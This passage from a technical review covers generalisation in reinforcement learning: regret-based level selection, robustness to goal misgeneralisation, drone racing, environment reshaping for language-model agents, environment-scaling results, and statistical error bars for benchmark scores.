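PAIRED's regret estimate depends on how good its antagonist is. If neither agent can solve a difficult level, the estimate is zero, the same as for a level whose goal is sealed off. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises PAIRED for leaving the antagonist without a learning signal. Training a new agent on each level until it stops improving would give a better estimate, but would take a lot of computation.

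Two later methods don't use an antagonist. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) generates random levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates for repeated training. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the levels it keeps. Mead and colleagues note that replay methods like these generally outperform learned level generators like PAIRED's.

One common estimate of regret, MaxMC, takes the highest return the agent has achieved in a level and subtracts the return it currently expects. A level the agent has never solved therefore gets a low score, however much the agent could improve there. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked this estimate on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task. It was slightly correlated with the agent's success rate, but not with how much the agent could still learn, so training often returned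 to levels the agent had already mastered. A nearly exact measure of regret, applied only to solvable levels, worked well, so the problem was the estimates rather than the use of regret.

Rutherford and colleagues proposed choosing levels by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. In the navigation task, agents trained this way did better on their worst levels than agents trained with PLR or ACCEL, though average success was similar.

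The same rule did poorly in Mead and colleagues' mazes with a key and door, perhaps because it depends only on whether the agent succeeds in the end. Their own estimate measures opportunities lost along the way. If the agent's predicted return rises to 0.8 near the goal and falls to 0.3 after a wrong turn, the loss is 0.5. They combined this estimate with a generator that builds each level while the agent explores it. The combination did best in the key-and-door mazes, especially large ones, but training took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

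Even exact regret can be a poor guide to choosing levels when the agent lacks information. Suppose the goal is behind one of two identical doors and a wrong choice ends the episode. The best policy for each level opens the correct door, but the agent can only guess, so its regret will be at least 0.5 in one of the two levels. An adversary could keep choosing these levels and never show the agent a maze where its regret is 0.4 and practice would help. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found that learning does stall in this way and developed a method that continues to improve the agent in the other levels.

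### Using regret against wrong goals

A wrong goal can reduce average return only slightly and still produce high regret in the few levels that expose it. Suppose an agent heads for the corner instead of the cheese, losing 0.8 of the possible return in 1% of training levels and nothing in the rest. The average loss is only 0.008, which ordinary training may never correct. But an adversary that seeks high regret will keep choosing the levels where the cheese is not in the corner, because regret there reaches 0.8.

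Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if the agent can see the whole level, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible falls at most ε short of the best return on any mixture of levels. Such a policy therefore cannot lose much return by pursuing a wrong goal, however rare the levels that distinguish it from the intended goal were in training.

Their experiments with PLR and ACCEL partly supported this. In the cheese maze, domain randomisation needed the cheese to be away from the corner in about 10% of training levels, while the regret-based methods needed this in 1% or fewer. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best return for every level, it worked in all three of their grid worlds even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals.

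ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in the world with keys and chests when it estimated regret from the agent's own best scores. The agent rarely scored well by chance when chests were scarce, so the estimate was too low. The choice of levels also depends on what the generator can produce. If no training level separates the two goals, PLR has none to replay, and ACCEL can help only if its random changes can create one. The reward must also be correct in these unusual levels, which is hard to ensure if the designer never thought of them.

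### Racing drones on unseen tracks

Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, used real drones to test varied training. Their drone has to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. They trained one policy on many simulated tracks at once, replacing each track when the policy's reward on it stopped changing.

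The researchers' generator draws a smooth closed curve through random points and places gates along it, facing the direction of flight, because gates placed at random often make a track that no drone could fly. Replacing it with one that placed gates uniformly at random halved the policy's score, which combined success and speed.

In simulation, the policy completed 69.8% of attempts on unseen tracks, compared with 2.4% for an earlier method that also varied the tracks. Specialist policies, each trained on one track, completed none. A version of the general policy that used camera images and some information about the drone's motion completed 60.8%. The table gives lap times in seconds on four human-designed tracks. The general policy had not trained on any of them, while each specialist was timed on the track it had trained on.

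| Track | Specialist, simulated | General policy, simulated | General policy, real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.55 | 2.94 | 3.27 |
| BigS | 4.10 | 4.51 | 4.63 |
| Kidney | 2.34 | 3.20 | 3.51 |
| SplitS | 4.70 | 5.14 | 5.28 |

The real drone completed every test flight on all four tracks. The general policy was about 14.5% slower than the specialists on average, and its laps took between 9% and 37% longer. If a designer needs the fastest lap on one known track, training the general policy further on that track can recover the lost speed. This took less than a quarter of the iterations needed to train a specialist from scratch, and the resulting laps were at least as fast as the specialist's.

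The specialists each seem to have memorised a route. When Green and colleagues added a gate on the path that one specialist already flew, it passed through the gate and then crashed, although it did not need to change course. Another turned right after the first gate of a new track, as its training track had required, and crashed. The general policy's success is evidence that it can handle new layouts of static gates. The researchers did not test moving gates, new kinds of obstacle or tracks very different from those their generator makes.

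### Reshaping a fixed environment with EnvHarness

Environments for language-model agents are harder to randomise. A software-repair task needs working code and tests to check the repair, and changing the task may make the tests wrong. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvHarness*, published in August, leave the original environment and its success check in place and add a layer of software around it. The layer can make three kinds of change, which they illustrate with the ALFWorld task of putting a clean mug on a desk:

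- A Stage changes the starting point, for example by hiding the mug in a drawer so that the agent has to search for it.
- A Contract changes what the agent can see or do. It might cut the room description to two sentences or remove a command that jumps straight to another location.
- A Chain joins two tasks, so that the agent must also heat a potato before the episode counts as a success.

A language model called EnvRigger chooses the Stages and Contracts. It examines an agent's successes and failures, identifies a weakness, writes a change that targets it and runs the agent again. If the task is now impossible or too easy, EnvRigger revises or rejects the change. For an agent that submits code without testing it, EnvRigger wrote a Contract that rejects the submission until the agent has run the tests.

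In the main experiments, the agent's network stayed fixed. A separate step turned its training episodes into short written advice, which the agent could consult during new tasks. EnvRigger and the agent used the same underlying model, so the advice did not come from a stronger model. The table shows the percentage success rate on held-out tasks, averaged over three runs.

| Test | No advice | Advice from original environments | Advice from reshaped environments |
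|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, same distribution | 62.6 | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| ALFWorld, outside the distribution | 60.7 | 61.4 | 70.4 |
| WebArena, tasks on websites | 38.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 47.7 | 49.9 | 52.6 |
| OfficeQA, questions about documents | 54.2 | 54.4 | 56.2 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 46.4 | 45.9 | 49.2 |

Reshaping helped on every test, but by only 2 to 3 points on most. On SWE-bench Verified and OfficeQA, the gain was about as large as the variation between runs. The 9-point gain on ALFWorld's unfamiliar tasks is the clearest sign of better generalisation.

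That gain disappeared when Huang and colleagues used reinforcement fine-tuning on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Reshaped environments raised its success on familiar kinds of ALFWorld task from 81.4% to 87.9%, but its success on unfamiliar kinds fell from 89.6% to 88.8%. The held-out tasks came from the same benchmarks as the training tasks, so the study does not show whether the agents would do better in an entirely different environment.

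### Do more synthetic environments keep helping?

Developers can also have language models write new environments, including their databases, tools and success checks. Several studies trained agents on growing numbers of these environments and tested them on separate tool-use benchmarks. In *Agent World Model* (2026), training on 10 environments made the agent much worse, probably because it overfitted to them. Training on 100 brought large gains, and training on 526 brought more. *Agent-World* (2026) went up to 1,978 environments, and the average score across four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after 500 environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) found diminishing returns much earlier, between 75 and 85 environments, perhaps because the later environments overlapped with earlier ones.

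An extra environment may differ from the others in its tools, its rules or merely its random seed. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured these differences separately, using models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They define loss as L = −log(success rate) and fit

L = L_∞ + K D^−α

D is the amount of one ingredient, such as the number of environments, K is a constant, and L_∞ is the loss that remains however much of that ingredient the developer adds. Doubling D multiplies the rest of the loss by 2^−α, so a larger α means a larger reduction.

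| What the developer doubles | α | Reduction in removable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate worlds, such as code repositories, apps or websites | 0.44 | 26% |
| Versions of a world with different tools or rules | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.24 to 0.27 | 15% to 17% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 7% |
| Random seeds that change only the content | 0.07 | 5% |

Adding environments helped more than adding tasks, and adding tasks helped more than adding attempts, in all 21 tested combinations of model, training algorithm and type of work. Most of the advantage came from new environments. In one comparison, agents trained on 64 software environments from a single code repository had an 18.0% success rate on unseen repositories, while agents given the same amount of training on 64 environments from eight repositories reached 26.1%. With few environments, adding tasks brought almost no benefit.

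Synthetic environments only partly substituted for real ones. In an equal mixture, each environment from the best generator was equivalent to about 0.71 real ones. With about nine synthetic environments for every real one, success was 5% lower than with the real ones alone. These results are consistent with the gains in *Agent-World*, which compared larger collections of environments with smaller ones rather than with real environments.

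Adding environments can reduce the performance of agents that work from images. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) assembled 200 visual environments and increased the number used in training while keeping total computing power fixed. Performance did not rise steadily with the number of environments, and at some sizes it fell. The researchers acknowledge that some environments may have received too little training. But He and colleagues also kept the amount of training nearly constant as they added environments, and their agents continued to improve.

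Conflicts between visual environments may explain part of the difference. When Zhu and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of environments, it scored 10.7% lower than separate models trained on one environment each. When they replaced the images with text descriptions of the same scenes, the mixed model scored only 1.3% lower. With images, an update that helped in one environment more often moved the network's weights in the wrong direction for another.

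They then chose 30 of the 200 environments to cover many different skills with little overlap or conflict. The table gives a 4-billion-parameter model's scores in unfamiliar environments. The multi-turn figures are normalised returns.

| Training environments | Single-turn success | Multi-turn score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 in total, drawn at random and spread evenly across categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
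| 30 selected for skills, overlap and conflict | 21.0 | 12.2 |

Selecting environments without checking for conflicts removed nearly all the benefit, even though the set still covered every skill. The multi-turn score was 6.8, lower than before training.

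## What a score on a varied benchmark shows

Ranking agents by their generalisation gap alone can put the worse agent first. An agent that scores 45 in its training levels and 44 in new ones has a gap of 1 point, while an agent that scores 90 and 50 has a gap of 40 points but scores higher in both sets of levels.

This also happens in real results. When Gu and colleagues renamed agents' actions, two of their Qwen3 models changed in opposite ways after trajectory fine-tuning. The "New names" column averages the scores with synonyms and with symbols.

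| Environment | Model | Original names | New names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 14B, before fine-tuning | 9.6 | 9.6 | 0 |
| WebShop | 14B, after fine-tuning | 88.9 | 82.9 | −6 |
| Maze | 8B, before fine-tuning | 80 | 68 | −12 |
| Maze | 8B, after fine-tuning | 16 | 26 | +10 |

In WebShop, fine-tuning opened a 6-point gap, but the model shopped far better whichever names were used. In the maze game, fine-tuning removed the gap, but only because the model had lost most of its ability to solve mazes.

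Kirk and colleagues see a case for measuring the gap between training and test returns. Research benchmarks are often unlike the tasks agents will eventually be used for, and training scores depend heavily on tuning, so a researcher may want to know how well an algorithm carries over what it learns, whatever its training score. But this would require generalisation to be a single quality, and a method that helps with one kind of change may hurt with another. They recommend comparing test returns on benchmarks built for a specific problem, such as visual distractions. The gap is still useful for diagnosis. If an agent has a low test return and a small gap, it probably hasn't learned the training task well either.

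### Was the altered task harder?

A score can also drop because the task has become harder. Researchers have used people, untrained models and solvability checks to rule this out, but each control has a weakness.

People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 altered games in HackAtari's human study, so those changes made the games easier for people. But people are not a neutral standard. In *On Structured Domain Generation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bono (2022) had 20 people who had shown they could play ordinary *Pac-Man* well play it with noise in the transitions. They did worse than trained agents under the same noise. One likely reason is that people may not react quickly enough when the noise drops Pac-Man beside a ghost. People fell further behind in one of the two mazes, which Bono attributes to its smaller size making such landings more common. Bono suggests that the usual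 alterations, such as changes to a game's objects, may suit people better than agents.

A model that has not trained in the environment avoids this problem, since it receives the same text as the trained agent. If a change makes the task harder, the untrained model's score should usually fall too. In TextCraft, new names lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 8.5 points before fine-tuning and by 4.5 afterwards, so the trained model's loss can be explained without memorised names. This comparison does not work when the untrained model can barely do the task. Qwen3-14B scored only 9.6 in WebShop before fine-tuning, so its score could not fall far, and its steadiness is weak evidence that the new names were as easy as the old ones.

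A solvability check, like the one Xu and colleagues used in AgentPerturb, guards against impossible tasks but doesn't show that the solution is as easy to find as before. Their agents had at most 200 turns on Toolathlon and 30 minutes on APEX-Agents, so an agent that needed a longer route could run out of time on a solvable task. The check could also be wrong, because the verifier was a language model.

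Difficulty ratings based on agents' scores also do not establish whether a task is inherently harder. Fei and colleagues sorted the LIBERO-Plus tasks into five levels by how accurately four models performed them. A task may be in the hardest level because it is harder for any robot, or because those four models share a weakness. Training a separate agent on the altered version, as Witty and colleagues did for *Amidar*, is a more direct check where this is practical.

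### Points lost and share lost

Even when a drop is real, its apparent size depends on whether researchers report it in points or as a share of the original score. On Toolathlon, Hunyuan-3-High fell from 16.0 to 8.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 32.0 to 24.1. They lost nearly the same number of points, 7.7 and 7.9, but this was 48% of Hunyuan's original score and 25% of DeepSeek's. Kimi-K3 lost the most points of the ten models, 9.0, but only 28% of its score. Qwen3.8-Max had the third-smallest loss in points, 4.9, but the third-largest as a share of its score, 41%.

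The loss in points is the number of extra failures per hundred tasks. The loss as a share of the original score relates those failures to what the agent could do before. Xu and colleagues use the share to compare robustness because a weak model can't lose many points. But the share is unstable when the original score is low. Qwen3.8-Max's original 12% was three tasks out of 25. With the same altered score, its loss would have been 56% if it had originally solved one more task, and 11% if it had solved one fewer.

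Someone choosing an agent for noisy conditions should look first at its score on the altered games, before considering how far it fell. IMPALA was brittle, losing more than half its performance on most of the HackAtari games in the human comparison, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports that its average across the wider set of variations was still above the level of expert human players.

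### How much of a score is chance?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger collection of possible tasks. For pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error of the success rate p over n independent tasks is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If an agent succeeds on 50% of 25 tasks, the standard error of its score is 10 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

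Making twelve variants of each task gives 300 episodes, and the formula would then put the error at only 2.9 points. But the variants are not independent, since an agent that cannot do the original task will probably fail most of its variants. Miller corrects for such clusters. When every cluster has m episodes and the results within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the correction becomes

SE = √(p(1 − p)(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / n)

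where n is now the total number of episodes. With a correlation of 0.5, the error is 7.4 points. If all twelve variants of a task always succeed or fail together, it is 10 points again, and the extra episodes have added nothing. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

Episodes played by game-playing agents are similarly clustered by trained network. A thousand episodes from one network are good evidence about that network but not about the algorithm that trained it, because training with another random seed may produce a network that relies on a different cue.

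Researchers can measure a drop more precisely than these figures suggest if they compare the original and altered versions of the same tasks. The standard error of the difference between scores A and B is

SE_diff = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ SE_A SE_B)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two sets of results. If both scores have an error of 10 points, the difference between them has an error of 14 points when ρ is 0 and 6 points when ρ is 0.8.

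None of these formulas corrects for a biased choice of tasks. Toolathlon has 79 tasks, and Xu and colleagues reported results for the 25 whose original and twelve altered versions all finished within their computing budget. If tasks that run quickly are also easier or more robust, the results will not represent the full benchmark, however many times the researchers repeat the runs.

#### Intervals for small benchmarks

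The usual 95% interval also assumes that errors are normally distributed, which is a poor approximation for small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks with known success rates. With 100 tasks, these intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If an agent fails every task, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the result is certain.

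Qwen3.8-Max succeeded on three of 25 tasks. The usual method gives an interval of −1% to 25% for its true success rate, which includes impossible negative rates. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that would make the observed result reasonably likely. The Wilson interval here is 4% to 30%.

#### Repeated runs

A language-model agent can also score differently each time it attempts the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent scored between 21.4% and 26.4%, so its reported score could vary by 5 points depending on which run was used. Turning off random sampling of the model's words did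 not remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text, after which the agent pursued different solutions.

Repeating the runs averages out this source of error, but only adding tasks reduces the error from having too few. In Miller's example, where the chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error for 25 tasks from 10 points to only 5.8.

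Repeated runs also measure reliability. The coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. A user who can check the answers and try again may care most about the 52.9% figure, whereas someone who leaves the agent unattended needs the 15.5% figure.

### Generated levels and separate factors

The cause of a drop in score may be unknown even when the drop is measured precisely. Kirk and colleagues argue that this is the main weakness of benchmarks made entirely by procedural generation. A seed determines the layout, objects and colours together, so the experimenter cannot change one without the others. The only real choice is how many levels the agent trains on. To find out which factor caused a failure, the experimenter has to label the generated levels or take the generator apart.

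Named parameters allow more specific tests than seeds do. An experimenter could train a robot with varying friction under normal gravity and with varying gravity under normal friction, then test it with both reduced. The robot would have seen each value in training but never the two together, so the test shows whether it can combine what it has learned. With seeds alone, an experimenter can't set up this test or confirm that a combination is new. CoinRun's seeds also could not reveal that the agent had learned the wrong goal, because none of them moved the coin.

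Procedural generation is useful because people can't design enough levels by hand. Agents can memorise a small set, as they did with four levels of *Zelda*, and a generator is often the only practical source of thousands of different layouts. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend combining procedural generation with direct control over the levels. In MiniHack, a set of dungeon games, the experimenter can specify as much of a level as an experiment needs and generate the rest. Kirk and colleagues also think testing on held-out seeds should be standard throughout reinforcement learning, since it at least detects when agents have memorised levels.

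Scores for separate factors can change how we interpret a total score. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports a robot model that scored 50.8% overall on LIBERO-Plus, below OpenVLA-OFT. The model had become much more robust to visual changes, but reworded instructions and new starting poses still lowered its score. A developer who saw only the total might have abandoned a method that worked for its purpose. However, *RoboSeed* notes that the categories in LIBERO-Plus differ in difficulty, so a model's lowest category score does not necessarily identify its greatest weakness.

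### Training on the test variations

Once a benchmark's variations are public, developers can train agents on them. The HackAtari paper warns that agents may overfit to its changes as the benchmark becomes popular. It still says that an agent trained only on the original game has likely learned the intended task if it can handle many variations, but this doesn't follow if the agent also trained on those variations.

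*See What Matters* (2026) describes how LIBERO-Plus comes with its own training episodes, so that researchers can study whether varied training helps. Fei and colleagues' model did much better on moved cameras after such training. They were open about the experiment, and it produced a more capable robot. But the resulting score measures how well the model learned those kinds of change, not how well it copes with kinds of change that were not in its training. *StarVLA-α* (2026) draws the same distinction and trains only on the original LIBERO data before testing on LIBERO-Plus.

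Researchers can fit their choice of method to a benchmark even if they keep its variations out of training, for example by trying twenty methods and publishing the one with the best LIBERO-Plus score. Holding back whole kinds of change, as Tajdini and colleagues did, gives a better test, as long as nobody uses the results to choose between methods.

Test designers can also hide the tasks or keep replacing them. ARC Prize keeps some ARC-AGI-3 games private. LiveBench, a language model benchmark, frequently updates its questions, but Bowyer and colleagues note that it averages only 55 examples per task. At a 50% success rate, the standard error for each task is nearly 7 percentage points. New questions may also differ in difficulty from the old ones, so comparing models fairly over time requires retesting the older models.

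An experimenter can test agents on an unfamiliar interface instead of unfamiliar tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues wrote their own harness for the software-repair benchmark, so no model they tested could have trained with it. DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% in the harness it had trained with and 31.4% in the new one. Another coding model, Devstral-2, rose from 34.9% to 63.5% with the same switch, so the two harnesses clearly differ in more than familiarity. DeepSWE-preview's 3-point loss therefore cannot measure how much it had overfitted to the old harness.
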